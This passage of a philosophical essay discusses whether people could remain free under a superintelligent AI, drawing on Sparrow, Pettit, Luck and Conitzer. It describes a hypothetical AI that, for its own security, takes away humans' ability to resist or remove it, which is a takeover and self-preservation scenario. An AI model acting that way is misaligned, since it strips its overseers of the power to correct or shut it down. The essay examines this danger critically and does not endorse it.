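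Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that treats people well, writing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow argues that humans could not pass it with a superintelligence, because they would be tempted to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

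Sparrow thinks that even if an AI consulted people before it acted, they would not be free unless they could also stop it. A government has to listen to its citizens because in the end they can overthrow it. People could be free alongside a superintelligence only if it were incapable of acting against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one with such limits.

If Pettit is right, loosening a cap does not in itself make people free. The Zookeeper interferes in nearly everything and the Gatekeeper in very little, but either could do whatever it liked to the humans under it. People would be free only if they had the power to resist, and the security motive gives an AI most reason to take that power away. A secure AI could safely allow people more wealth, knowledge or children, but not a real chance of removing it.

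Morgan Luck, another philosopher, disagrees about how much this matters. In remarks printed in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he says that if domination by a super-AI were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the AI was the right kind of agent. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. A misaligned AI would not be that kind of agent overall, but it might come close within the small part of the universe it left to humans. They would have no way to make it keep doing so.

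Freedom can also mean that people's decisions are their own. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a related post, argues that humans could keep this kind of freedom. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does without making that person's choices, and a superintelligence could likewise carry out people's decisions without making them. The danger is that it might influence people so deeply that their decisions were no longer their own.

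The post suggests imagining all the lives a person might lead, discarding those in which someone rewrites the person's brain or swindles them, and seeing what the person decides in the rest. The AI could not skip the person's own thinking, because the answer depends on it. A commenter objected that real people would defer to the AI and lose skills such as resisting short-term urges. The author replied that the imagined lives would still show what people would decide. That may be so, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped making decisions in real life. To give people practice in using their own judgement, an AI might have to let them make mistakes it could easily prevent.

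Another of Conitzer's memoirs raises a harder problem for the test. A human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, because an ant able to understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant. People can learn far more than ants, so they could judge many of the options a superintelligence might offer. To judge the rest, they would need larger minds, whose size would depend on how much matter and compute the AI let them have.
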